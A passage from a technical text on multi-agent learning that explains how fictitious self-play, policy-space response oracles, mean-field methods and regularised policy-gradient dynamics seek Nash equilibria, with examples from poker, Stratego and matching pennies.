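The agents also need a rule for which policy to play during training. If they all used their average policies, each would face its opponents' averages, as intended, but would record no best-response actions for its own average network to imitate. Using only best responses would provide those actions, but each agent would again face its opponents' latest policies. NFSP therefore has each agent use its best-response network in a fraction η of games and its average network in the rest. With η = 0.1, an agent mostly meets its opponent's average, shifted slightly in the direction that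 average is moving. Progress stalled when η was 0.5.

In Leduc poker, NFSP brought exploitability down to 0.06. Heinrich and Silver also trained an ordinary deep Q-learner and recorded its average behaviour without letting the agents play it, but that average did not approach equilibrium. A Q-learner's data come from its own rapidly changing and nearly deterministic play, whereas NFSP's average policy changes more and more slowly and gives the networks steadier data. In two-player limit Texas hold'em, NFSP lost to the three best programs of a 2014 competition by 52, 17 and 14 thousandths of a big blind per hand, compared with 750 for a player that always folds.

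The approximations make NFSP converge more slowly than exact fictitious play. *Monte Carlo Neural Fictitious Self-Play* (2019) reports that in matching pennies, exact fictitious play converged in 200 iterations, while NFSP took more than 3,000. Researchers still use NFSP with newer learning algorithms. *BluffJAX* (2026), a set of bluffing games for testing agents, combines it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that adjusts action probabilities directly.

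### Growing a pool of policies

Fictitious play gives every past response the same weight, including poor ones from early in training. The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, chooses the weights by solving a small game between the policies found so far. Lanctot and colleagues generalized it in 2017 to policies that agents learn by reinforcement learning, under the name policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The method has five steps:

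1. Give each agent a pool of policies, often just one that acts at random.
2. Play every combination of pool policies against each other and record the average returns in a payoff table.
3. Compute a meta-strategy for each agent, which is a probability distribution over its pool.
4. Train a new policy for each agent against opponents that draw a policy from their meta-strategy at the start of each game.
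5. If no new policy earns more than the agent's meta-strategy does, stop. Otherwise add the new policies to the pools and return to step 2.

The weights chosen in step 3 determine the training method. Putting all the weight on the latest policy gives the retraining cycle, and equal weights give a form of fictitious play. Double oracle takes its weights from a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table.

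Rock-paper-scissors shows how the pool grows. A win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, and both agents start with only Rock.

| Each agent's pool | Equilibrium of the table | Best response in the full game | Its return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, Paper | Paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, Paper, Scissors | 1/3 each | All three tie | 0 |

In the second row, Paper beats Rock and draws with itself, so the equilibrium of the small game gives Rock no weight. The best response to Paper is Scissors, which completes the pool. With equal weights on Rock and Paper, the best response would have been Paper again, since it earns 1/2 on average while Scissors earns 0. Fictitious play uses training time on such repeats, and Lanctot and colleagues point out that it can change the weights only by repeating a response.

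The stopping rule works for the following reason. Let σ be a Nash equilibrium of the payoff table, and suppose that no policy outside agent i's pool earns more than Uᵢ(σ) against σ₋ᵢ. No policy inside the pool earns more either, because σ is an equilibrium of the small game. Therefore

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(σ)

for every policy πᵢ′ in the full game. A mixture's return is a weighted average of its members' returns, so mixing cannot beat σ. If this holds for every agent, σ is a Nash equilibrium of the full game by definition. The agents are also mutually consistent, provided that each one deploys its whole meta-strategy, because the mixture that each responds to is the one the others use.

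In a finite game with exact best responses, the procedure must stop. A response that improves on σ cannot already be in the pool, so every repetition adds at least one new deterministic policy, and the game has only finitely many of these. But the procedure may have to add all of them, as it did in rock-paper-scissors.

### Where the guarantee weakens

In practice, step 4 relies on reinforcement learning, which may miss the best response. If the policies it finds fall short of the best response by at most δ, stopping guarantees only that no agent can gain more than δ. The developer usually does not know δ, for the same reason that a trained adversary gives only a lower bound in testing. The payoff table can also contain errors. If every entry is within e of the true value, an agent at an equilibrium of the table may still be able to gain up to 2e by switching to another policy in its pool.

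The payoff table grows exponentially with the number of agents. With 20 policies per agent, the table has 400 entries for two agents and 3.2 million for five. Finding a Nash equilibrium of the table is PPAD-hard if the game is not zero-sum.

The proof above does not assume a zero-sum game, but in other games the equilibrium that PSRO finds may be a poor one. In the shared-payoff game from the earlier discussion of separate training runs, both agents earn 10 if they both choose A and 4 if they both choose C. If both pools start with only C, neither agent can improve, because every other action earns 0 against C. PSRO therefore stops immediately at a true equilibrium worth 4, without finding the one worth 10.

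Lanctot and colleagues saw this as a form of overfitting, since an agent trained to respond to one equilibrium is prepared only for opponents that play it. Even in zero-sum games, the agent gets no practice in situations that the equilibrium never reaches. They therefore gave every policy in the pool a minimum probability in the meta-strategy. New policies then train against more varied opponents, but the meta-strategy is no longer an exact equilibrium of the payoff table.

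### How well the pools perform

The 2017 laser-tag experiments used a faster approximation called deep cognitive hierarchies. It fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all in parallel, rather than adding policies one at a time. Each level trains against slightly outdated copies of the levels below it. Lanctot and colleagues compared this method with independent learners by measuring the proportion of reward lost when agents from separate runs play together.

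| Laser-tag map | Loss, independent learners | Loss, ten-level hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| small2 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| small3 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| small4 | 71.7% | 15.0% |

The average returns published for small3 imply a loss of 13.1 per cent for the hierarchy, not 8.2. On small4, agents from separate training runs earned 15.90 together with the hierarchy and 5.71 with independent learning. Agents that had trained together earned slightly less with the hierarchy, 18.72 instead of 20.15. Most of the benefit came from the first few levels, with a loss of 24.6 per cent at three levels and 15.6 per cent at five.

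In Leduc poker, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO and its parallel version reduced NashConv faster than NFSP at first, perhaps because they weighted the old policies better. Their progress later levelled off, and NFSP ended up less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that NFSP learns more accurate probabilities for situations late in a hand because its average network mixes separately in each situation, whereas PSRO mixes only between whole policies at the start. PSRO and its parallel version won more against weak fixed opponents, so they may have given up some precision to become better at exploiting mistakes.

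Later research has mostly been about which policies to add. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, prove that for every rule that computes the meta-strategy from the payoff table alone, and for every N, there is a zero-sum game with N actions in which PSRO either never reaches equilibrium or must first add every action. Some of these games have an equilibrium that uses only a few actions, which a rule with information about the full game could find in a few steps.

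Their own method, Global PSRO, trains several candidate responses against different mixtures. For each candidate, it estimates how exploitable the pool's best mixture would be if that candidate were added. It then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate, along with the opponent trained to make that estimate. Zhang and colleagues compared Global PSRO with 13 other versions of PSRO in 13-card Goofspiel, a game in which two players bid cards for prizes. The figures below are the estimated exploitability of the best mixture over each pool, averaged over four runs. All methods had the same number of game steps.

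| Method | After 19.2 million steps | After 153.6 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Global PSRO | 0.305 | 0.046 |
| NeuPL (one network stores the whole pool) | 0.244 | 0.132 |
| PSD-PSRO (rewards new policies for being different) | 0.554 | 0.149 |
| PSRO, weights from an evolutionary ranking | 0.459 | 0.178 |
| Anytime PSRO (mixture hardest to exploit in the full game) | 0.404 | 0.191 |
| PSRO, Nash equilibrium of the table | 0.579 | 0.193 |
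| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.230 |
| PSRO, Lanctot and colleagues' rule from 2017 | 0.667 | 0.366 |

For NeuPL and PSD-PSRO, the table shows the version that finished best. Global PSRO led clearly by the end, but in Kuhn poker, which has only three cards, plain PSRO with a Nash equilibrium did slightly better. The Goofspiel figures have two weaknesses. They come from trained opponents, which may have missed some of the possible gain. They also describe the best mixture available in the pool, which the algorithm would not necessarily deploy.

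Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Simulation-Free PSRO* that simulating games to fill in the payoff table takes up most of PSRO's running time. Their version removes these simulations and keeps only a limited window of policies. They report considerably lower exploitability than earlier methods of this kind.

It is less clear that a pool is worth having at all. In the 7,000 training runs by Rudolph and colleagues, the original versions of NFSP and PSRO failed to beat well-tuned policy-gradient methods (the subject of the next section), which update both agents' current policies. NFSP came close in a few cases. PSRO did badly in three of the five games, and in a version of the board game Hex with hidden moves it found exact equilibria from some random seeds but not others. Each run lasted only 10 million steps, and the study did not test newer variants of PSRO. Zhang and colleagues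 compared their method only with other members of the PSRO family, so neither study shows how the best pool methods of 2026 would do against policy gradients.

### Responding to a crowd

A payoff table is impractical for a thousand drivers on a road network. Mean-field games avoid the problem by treating the other agents as a single population. They assume that all agents are alike and that each is too small to affect the whole, so an agent needs to know only the mean field ν, which is the distribution of the population over states and actions at each time. While ν stays fixed, the agent faces an ordinary single-agent problem.

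Let J(π; ν) be the return of one agent with policy π in a crowd that behaves as ν, and let ν^π be the crowd behaviour that results when everyone uses π. Guo and Laurière (2026), in *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games*, define a mean-field Nash equilibrium as a pair (π, ν) that meets two conditions:

- Optimality: J(π; ν) ≥ J(π′; ν) for every policy π′.
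- Consistency: ν = ν^π.

These are again optimality and mutual consistency, but with a belief about the crowd rather than about opponents. Here, consistency is a separate equation that an algorithm has to solve.

The solution is also useful for finite populations. Guo and Laurière show that if a large enough number of agents all use a mean-field equilibrium policy, none can gain more than a small ε by switching to another policy that depends only on time and the agent's own state. They prove this for games in which the crowd affects rewards continuously and does not affect how agents move between states. In a road network with 50 drivers, 20 updates of a mean-field method took 0.076 seconds, compared with about 120 seconds for 20 updates of a standard method for finite games, although the two results may not have been equally accurate.

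The obvious way to find an equilibrium is fixed-point iteration. This method starts with a guess about the crowd's behavior, computes a best response to it, works out how the crowd would behave if everyone adopted that response, and repeats. *Machine Learning Methods for Large Population Games with Applications in Operations Research* (2024) explains that if an update changes neither the policy nor the crowd's behavior, both equilibrium conditions hold.

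The iteration may never reach the equilibrium. Suppose drivers choose between two roads, and let p be the share on road 1. Road 1 is shorter and gives each driver a payoff of 0.2 − p, while road 2 gives −(1 − p). The payoffs are equal at the equilibrium, p = 0.6. If drivers expect an even split, road 1 looks better and they all take it. They then expect it to be full, so they all take road 2, and after that they all return to road 1. Each policy is optimal for the expected crowd but always produces a different one. The iteration fails to converge because a tiny change in p around 0.6 switches the best response from one road to the other.

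Fictitious play helps here as well. Drivers respond to the average crowd over all past iterations, and each new iteration changes that average less than the last, so it settles at 0.6. Damping is similar but gives the newest crowd a fixed weight. It can stop overshooting, but Guo and Laurière show that it does not help when agents are strongly attracted to what others do, because any departure from an even split then grows.

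Another remedy is the smooth best response described earlier, with τ setting the amount of smoothing. With τ = 1 the two-road iteration converges, but to 53 per cent on road 1 instead of 60. With τ = 0.1 the smoothed solution is much closer, at 58 per cent, but the iteration oscillates again unless it is damped. *Approximately Solving Continuous-Time Mean Field Games with Finite State Spaces* (2026) describes this trade-off in general terms, saying that enough smoothing guarantees convergence, but to a point that may be a poor approximation of the Nash equilibrium.

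None of these methods is best everywhere. Guo and Laurière simulated a crowd moving through a concert room, where agents want to be near certain spots but dislike crowded cells. After 1,000 updates, plain fixed-point iteration was still oscillating at high exploitability. With mild crowding and no random movement, online mirror descent, which adjusts the current policy gradually instead of computing best responses, reduced exploitability to 0.0077. When crowding mattered ten times as much, online mirror descent with the same step size remained highly exploitable, and a smoothed form of fictitious play achieved the lowest exploitability, 0.53. According to *Bounded Rationality Equilibrium Learning in Mean Field Games* (2024), the convergence theory for fictitious play and online mirror descent requires monotonicity, which roughly means that agents prefer to avoid crowds.

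Deep learning versions keep the same loop but replace the exact calculations with approximations. They learn an approximate best response by reinforcement learning against a fixed crowd, then estimate the resulting crowd with simulated agents or a learned model of the population's density. *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) combines smoothed responses with optional averaging over past crowds. In *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games* (2022), the average crowd is the one that would result if an equal share of the population followed each earlier best response. A mean-field form of PSRO keeps a pool of policies, finds best responses to the crowd that a mixture of them produces, and adds those responses to the pool.

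Averaging can disturb consistency when the crowd affects how agents move, for example when traffic slows them down. Each past crowd arose under its own traffic conditions. A single policy that reproduces the average choices at every time and place will create new conditions, and Guo and Laurière warn that the resulting crowd may differ from the averaged one. They therefore treat the averaged crowd as the main output of fictitious play and consider the policy derived from it useful mainly once the iterations are close to consistent.

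## Updating all the policies together

Fictitious play and PSRO both output a mixture of earlier policies, because the latest policy alone may be easy to beat. Another family of methods keeps only the current policies. The agents play one another, and after each batch of games every agent shifts its policy slightly in the direction that raises its return. Neural networks already learn through small steps like these, and when training ends the developer has a single policy per agent to deploy.

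The policies often never stop changing, but if they do, they are mutually consistent. Each agent computes its update from games against the others' current policies, so once all the policies stop changing, every agent is responding to the policies that the others actually use. Those responses may not be optimal. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) proves that stable fixed points are local Nash equilibria, in which no agent can gain by changing its policy a little. In a normal-form game whose agents adjust their action probabilities directly, a local Nash equilibrium is also a full Nash equilibrium. An agent's return is linear in its own probabilities, so if some distant policy earned more, a small step towards it would earn more too. An agent whose policy is a neural network may still gain from a large change.

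### Small steps that spiral outwards

Suppose agent 1 chooses a number x to minimize the loss xy, while agent 2 chooses a number y to minimize the loss −xy. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0, because if either agent's number were not zero, the other agent could lower its loss without limit. Matching pennies is the same game on a different scale. If the agents show Heads with probabilities 1/2 + u and 1/2 + v, their returns are 1/2 + 2uv and 1/2 − 2uv.

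Agent 1's loss rises with x at the rate y, and agent 2's loss rises with y at the rate −x. If both agents step downhill at the same time with step size η, the new numbers are

x′ = x − ηy  and  y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding them makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

*A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (Gidel, Berard and colleagues, 2018) uses this result to explain why gradient training fails in some two-player problems. With η = 0.1, the squared distance from equilibrium grows by 1 per cent per step. Agents that start at distance 1 are at distance 1.64 after 100 steps and 145 after 1,000. With smaller steps, the agents still spiral outward, but they move away less on each turn. Over one full turn around the equilibrium, the squared distance grows by 87 per cent with η = 0.1 and by about 6 per cent with η = 0.01.

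The agents move at right angles to the line that joins them to the equilibrium. With infinitely small steps they would circle it, as in the earlier matching-pennies example, but each real step follows the tangent and lands slightly outside the circle. Balduzzi and colleagues analyze such motion with a matrix that records how each agent's slope changes with each agent's choice. For the xy game it is

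| Change in the slope of | as x rises | as y rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's loss** | 0 | 1 |
| **Agent 2's loss** | −1 | 0 |

Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which pulls the agents towards a resting point or pushes them away, and an antisymmetric part, which rotates them. In potential games the matrix is symmetric, and gradient steps descend a single function. In the xy game it is antisymmetric, so it rotates the agents without pulling them towards the resting point.

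If agent 2 waits to see agent 1's new number before it moves, the agents' distance from the equilibrium stays bounded, but they still never reach it. Gidel and colleagues show that the average of all past positions then converges, whereas with simultaneous steps even the average moves away.

### Adding a penalty

Now add 0.1x² to agent 1's loss and 0.1y² to agent 2's. The penalties add 0.2x and 0.2y to the slopes, so with a step size of 0.1

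x′ = x − 0.1(y + 0.2x) = 0.98x − 0.1y

y′ = y − 0.1(−x + 0.2y) = 0.98y + 0.1x

Each step now multiplies the squared distance by 0.98² + 0.1² = 0.9704, so the agents spiral inwards. Starting at distance 1, they reach distance 0.22 after 100 steps. The penalty replaces the two zeros on the matrix's diagonal with 0.2, and these entries pull the agents inwards.

The pull has to outweigh the overshoot of each step. If α is the strength of the penalty (0.2 here), the factor is (1 − ηα)² + η², which is below 1 only when

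η < 2α / (1 + α²)

A weaker penalty requires smaller steps. The step size must be below about 0.38 for α = 0.2 and below 0.02 for α = 0.01.

This penalty pulls both agents towards zero, which is the equilibrium here, but a developer normally doesn't know where the equilibrium is. Suppose the losses are (x − 1)(y − 1) and −(x − 1)(y − 1), so the equilibrium is at (1, 1). With the same penalties, the agents settle at about (1.15, 0.77), where the pull towards zero balances the pull from the losses.

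For policies, the usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference policy ρ, which measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL(π, ρ) = Σₐ π(a) log( π(a) / ρ(a) )

Each agent then maximizes its return minus α times this divergence. If ρ gives every action the same probability, the agents converge to a quantal response equilibrium, where each plays a smooth best response to the other, with α setting the amount of smoothing. In a one-round game with n actions, the divergence from the uniform policy lies between 0 and log n, so no agent can increase its return by more than α log n by switching policies. With two actions and α = 0.1, this bound is about 0.069.

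One way to remove the shift is to reduce α gradually, along with the step size. Another is to make the agents' resting point the new reference each time they settle, then continue training. In the example with the equilibrium at (1, 1), the first reference is 1.414 away from the equilibrium. The agents settle at a distance of 0.277, then 0.054, then 0.011, so each round reduces the distance by a factor of about five. When the policies settle at their own reference, the penalty is at its minimum and no longer pulls them away, so the resting point is an equilibrium of the original game.

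Extrapolation avoids the shift without any reference. Both agents take a trial step, measure their slopes at the point they reach, and then take the real step from where they started. In the xy game this gives x′ = x − ηy − η²x. The last term acts like a penalty of strength η, but it pulls towards the equilibrium wherever the equilibrium is. Gidel and colleagues calculate a factor of 1 − η² + η⁴, or 0.9901 for η = 0.1. (A later section covers learners that predict each other's next steps.)

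### Regularised Nash dynamics and magnetic mirror descent

DeepNash, a program that DeepMind presented in 2022, uses a moving reference to play Stratego. In this board game each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and sees an opposing piece's type only when it fights. The training method, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), puts the penalty into the rewards:

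R̃ᵢ = Rᵢ − α log( πᵢ(aᵢ) / ρᵢ(aᵢ) ) + α log( π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) / ρ₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ) )

Each agent receives a penalty for departing from its reference policy and a bonus equal to its opponent's penalty. The altered game is therefore still zero-sum, as *NashDreamer* (2026) points out. Once the policies converge in the altered game, they become the new reference policies.

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a simpler rule, magnetic mirror descent. It leaves the rewards alone and changes the update:

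πₜ₊₁ = arg max over π of E[Q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ)

The new policy should favour actions with high estimated returns, stay near the reference policy (the "magnet"), and stay near the current policy. For a finite set of actions, the solution is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [ πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · exp(ηQ(a)) ]^(1/(1+αη))

Sokota and colleagues prove that if both agents in a two-agent zero-sum normal-form game update this way at the same time, their policies approach the regularised equilibrium exponentially fast. The step size η must be at most α/L², where L measures how strongly one agent's policy affects the other's payoffs. The divergence from the regularised equilibrium shrinks at least as fast as (1/(1 + ηα))ᵗ. As in the xy game, the proof fails without the penalty, because α = 0 allows no positive step size.

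For games of several moves, the proof requires a special way of representing policies. Reinforcement learning researchers prefer to apply the update separately in each situation, using ordinary Q-values. That version also converged in Sokota and colleagues' experiments, though no theorem guaranteed it. With a shrinking penalty or a moving magnet, it approached Nash equilibrium in small games about as fast as counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard method for solving poker games, which has to average over past policies. An improved version of counterfactual regret minimisation was still the fastest. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent reached an exploitability of 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while an earlier regularised method took 200,000.

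*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method reaches a regularised equilibrium through self-play in two-agent zero-sum games with hidden information. "Best-iterate" means that some policy during training comes close to the equilibrium, though not necessarily the last one. With a fixed magnet, exploitability never falls to zero, and *NashDreamer* reports no known convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent with a changing magnet or a shrinking penalty.

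### Ordinary policy gradients with better settings

In the 2022 experiments, PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, did not reliably become less exploitable as training went on. But Sokota and colleagues had tuned only their own method and left PPO at its default settings. Rudolph and colleagues suspected that these settings caused the problem. PPO has the same three ingredients as the tuned method. It favours actions that did well, limits how far each update can change the policy, and can give a bonus for entropy (randomness), which acts like a pull towards the uniform policy. Developers usually tune that bonus for single-agent tasks, so they set it lower than Sokota and colleagues had found useful in games.

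Rudolph and colleagues studied this question in the 7,000 training runs described earlier. They tried 50 settings of each of seven algorithms in each of five games, with three random seeds, for 5,250 runs. They then repeated the five best settings for each algorithm and game with ten new seeds, for another 1,750. PPO, its close relative phasic policy gradient, and magnetic mirror descent did best and were roughly equal. R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse, and an algorithm based on counterfactual regret minimisation was never competitive.

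The three best methods keep policy updates small in different ways, so the exact form of the update seems to matter less than having enough regularisation. The evidence is narrow, since four of the five games are versions of tic-tac-toe or Hex with hidden moves. Preliminary tests also suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving after the 10 million steps allowed.

### Stratego since 2025

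DeepNash won 42 of its 50 counted games on the website Gravon in 2022. But *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that most of the best players had left the site by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it. The paper's program, Ataraxos, is much stronger than DeepNash and cost far less to train.

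| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty during training | Moving reference | Fixed reference, shrinking weight |
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 chips for a week, then 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Search before each move | Essentially none | 1,000 simulated continuations |

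Ataraxos starts training with a strong penalty and large updates, then reduces both together. Sokota and colleagues give the same reason as in the xy game, that keeping updates proportional to the penalty damps the cycles. The reference policy for moves picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The program stayed weak when the penalty shrank too slowly. When the penalty shrank too fast, the program improved quickly at first but lost its randomness, after which it could hardly learn and was often easy to exploit.

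Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, in a 20-game series with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. He earned $100 for each win. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

Ataraxos's search results show how much a best response to the wrong opponent can weaken play. Before each move, Ataraxos samples possible identities for the hidden pieces and simulates the game with its own trained policy playing both sides. It then applies one more magnetic mirror descent update to the current decision. The table gives playing strength on the Elo scale, where higher is better.

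| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Trained policy without search | 2095 |
| Search with both penalties | 2218 |
| Search without the pull towards the random reference | 2174 |
| Search without the pull towards the trained policy | 1733 |

Without the pull towards the trained policy, the search comes close to a pure best response to simulated copies of itself, and it plays far worse than with no search at all. Sokota and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to quirks of the trained policy that other opponents do not share.

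Winning against people does not prove that Ataraxos is near equilibrium. KataGo was also far better than any human when adversaries trained against it found a weakness, and one person has little time to search for weaknesses in a 20-game series. Stratego is too large to calculate Ataraxos's exploitability exactly.

Similar training has since worked in another game with hidden information. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) trained an agent for a real-time strategy game with plain policy-gradient self-play, using four graphics processors for seven days. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. However, a running average of the network's parameters consistently played better than the latest parameters.

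### Beyond two-agent zero-sum games

Ataraxos also set records in the cooperative card game Hanabi and in dou dizhu, in which two players team up against a third. The convergence theorems do not cover either game. With more than two agents, even the zero-sum property guarantees little. Balduzzi and colleagues note that adding a player whose loss is minus the sum of all the others' losses makes any game zero-sum.

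Part of the difficulty is that computing a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard in general, even for one-round games between two agents. This means it is at least as hard as every problem in PPAD, a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be hard to find. In the standard example, one-way roads join an enormous number of points, with at most one road into each point and one road out. A short program gives the neighbours of any point. Given a point with a road out but none in, the task is to find another point with only one road. Such a point must exist because the number of points is finite, but the route to it may be exponentially long.

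This limits learning as well as direct computation. A computer can simulate the learning agents, so no learning method can reach equilibrium in every game within a reasonable number of easily computed updates unless all PPAD problems have efficient solutions. This is a worst-case result, and many games are easy.

Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) recount in *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* that the problem is hard in Markov games even for two agents who take turns, if their policies may depend only on the current state. They prove that a method similar to extrapolation converges in Markov games with any number of agents under two conditions. First, only one agent may control how the state changes. Second, whenever the agents' actions are coordinated so that no agent would gain by committing in advance to a policy of its own, the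 agents must still be at a Nash equilibrium if each randomises separately with the same overall probabilities as before. This second condition holds in all two-agent zero-sum games and in some networks of pairwise contests. When both conditions hold, the method reaches an ε-Nash equilibrium in a number of steps proportional to 1/ε².

### Rules that depend only on the current policies

PPAD-hardness limits how fast agents can learn. Hart and Mas-Colell's 2003 theorem, which came up earlier, shows that some rules can miss even a game's only equilibrium, however long they run. These are deterministic, continuous-time rules that are "uncoupled", meaning that an agent's motion depends only on the current policies and its own payoffs. The exact statement adds two assumptions:

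- The motion varies smoothly with the joint policy.
- Near the equilibrium, a linear approximation is enough to decide whether the agents approach it. This excludes borderline cases such as perfect circling.

Hart and Mas-Colell's counterexample uses three agents with two actions each, but matching pennies shows the same idea. Agent 1 is indifferent whenever agent 2 shows Heads half the time. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, there are payoffs for agent 2 that make the only equilibrium one in which agent 1 shows Heads with probability p and agent 2 with probability 1/2. Agent 1 can't see those payoffs. To stay at the equilibrium in all these games, it must keep its policy unchanged at every p whenever agent 2 mixes evenly, so it doesn't move towards the right p for the game it is playing. The same holds for agent 2. In the matrix for the xy game, the diagonal entries, where the penalty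 put 0.2, must therefore be zero. If the policies then move towards the equilibrium along one direction, they move away from it at an equal rate along another.

A fixed penalty supplies diagonal entries but moves the resting point away from the Nash equilibrium. R-NaD's moving reference is a form of memory, and the theorem covers only rules without memory. In a two-agent zero-sum game, an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's, so restricting it to an uncoupled rule does not deprive it of any payoff information.

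In 2023, Milionis and colleagues proved a broader result that holds even if the agents know all the payoffs. For some games, no deterministic rule leads to Nash equilibrium from every starting point if it moves the joint policy continuously or maps it continuously to the next one. The obstacle is topological. If a game's equilibria form a closed loop, for example, a rule that drew every joint policy onto the loop and kept it there would shrink a solid space without holes onto a ring, which no continuous motion can do.

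These games are exceptional because slightly different payoffs would change the shape of the set of equilibria. But Milionis and colleagues also prove a version for approximate equilibria that applies to a set of games of positive measure, so randomly chosen payoffs have some chance of producing a game in that set. In those games, no continuous rule converges to the set of ε-Nash equilibria when ε is small enough.

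### Paths that jump

*Paths to Equilibrium in Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and colleagues, 2024) studies sequences of joint policies under a much looser restriction. An agent that is best responding must keep its policy, while any other agent may switch to any policy, even a worse one. The paper calls such a sequence a satisficing path and proves that from any starting joint policy in any finite normal-form game, some satisficing path reaches a Nash equilibrium in finitely many steps.

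In matching pennies, suppose both agents start with "always Heads". Agent 1 is winning, so it must keep its policy. If agent 2 switched to its best response, "always Tails", the familiar cycle would begin. Suppose instead that agent 2 switches to showing Heads with probability 1/4. It now earns 3/4 but could earn 1, so it may still change its policy. Agent 1 now earns 1/4 but could earn 3/4 by showing Tails, so it may change its policy too. Both agents can then switch to showing each side half the time, which is the equilibrium.

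The general proof works the same way. Agents that are best responding are satisfied and cannot change their policies, so the path first makes as many agents as possible dissatisfied. If all of them are dissatisfied, they can switch to an equilibrium in one update. If some agents stay satisfied however the dissatisfied agents change their policies while remaining dissatisfied, Yongacoglu and colleagues show that the dissatisfied agents can reach an equilibrium by changing only their own policies. The path needs at most as many updates as there are agents.

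The theorem is compatible with the impossibility results because it guarantees only that a path exists, not that a fixed rule will find one. Yongacoglu and colleagues choose every step centrally with full knowledge of the game, and they warn that the construction is not a learning algorithm. The steps also need not vary continuously with the current policies. In the example, agent 1 stays at "always Heads" while agent 2 shows Heads at least half the time, but may jump to an even mixture as soon as agent 2 shows Heads slightly less than half the time.

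Agents can, however, find such a path by chance. In algorithms such as regret testing, an agent keeps its policy if it does nearly as well as a best response and otherwise draws a new one at random, much as agents redraw their beliefs in Wang and Wu's process. Random draws almost never hit an exact equilibrium, so these algorithms aim for an approximate one, and the search can still take a very long time. If two agents in matching pennies both redraw their probabilities uniformly, the chance that both land within 0.01 of 1/2 is 1 in 2,500. For ten agents with two actions each, the chance that all land that close to a single mixed equilibrium is about 1 in 10¹⁷.

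## Beliefs about hidden information

How much a poker bet reveals about the bettor's cards depends on the bettor's policy. A player who never bluffs bets only with a good hand, but if a player bets every hand, the bet reveals nothing. An agent that sees only part of the state therefore has to infer the hidden part from its assumptions about the other agents' policies, and if those assumptions are wrong, its inference will be wrong too.

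### What a bet means

A small betting game shows the effect. The pot holds 2. The bettor gets a strong or a weak hand with equal probability, and only the bettor sees it. If the bettor checks, the game ends, and a strong hand wins the pot while a weak hand loses it. If the bettor bets 1, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or match the bet and see the hand.

| Course of play | Bettor's return, strong hand | Bettor's return, weak hand |
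|---|---|---|
| Check | 2 | 0 |
| Bet, caller folds | 2 | 2 |
| Bet, caller calls | 3 | −1 |

The caller's return is always 2 minus the bettor's. Suppose the bettor bets every strong hand and a share b of its weak hands. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a bet comes from a strong hand:

P(strong | bet) = (1/2) / (1/2 + b/2) = 1 / (1 + b)

If b = 1/3, this probability is 3/4. Calling then earns (3/4)(−1) + (1/4)(3) = 0, the same as folding, so the caller is willing to mix. If the caller calls with probability c, the bettor earns 2(1 − c) − c = 2 − 3c by betting a weak hand and 0 by checking it. These payoffs are equal when c = 2/3. With a strong hand, the bettor then earns 8/3 by betting and 2 by checking. Bluffing with one third of weak hands and calling two thirds of the time is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which the bettor earns 4/3 on average and the caller 2/3.

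Now suppose the caller assumes that the bettor never bluffs. It concludes from every bet that the bettor has a strong hand and that calling would certainly lose 1, so it always folds. The bettor's best response is to bet every hand, which earns it 2 each time and leaves the caller with nothing. The caller's only mistake is the policy it assumed, since it applied Bayes' rule correctly and responded optimally to the result.

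A caller that tracked how often the bettor bets could discover the mistake, because the bettor bets in every round but has a strong hand in only half of them. If the caller then assumes that the bettor always bluffs with a weak hand, it infers that a bet comes from a strong hand with probability only 1/2. Calling now earns 1 on average, so the caller always calls, and the bettor should stop bluffing. The agents are back in the matching-pennies cycle, except that the probability of a strong hand given a bet now changes along with the policies.

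### Actions that nobody takes

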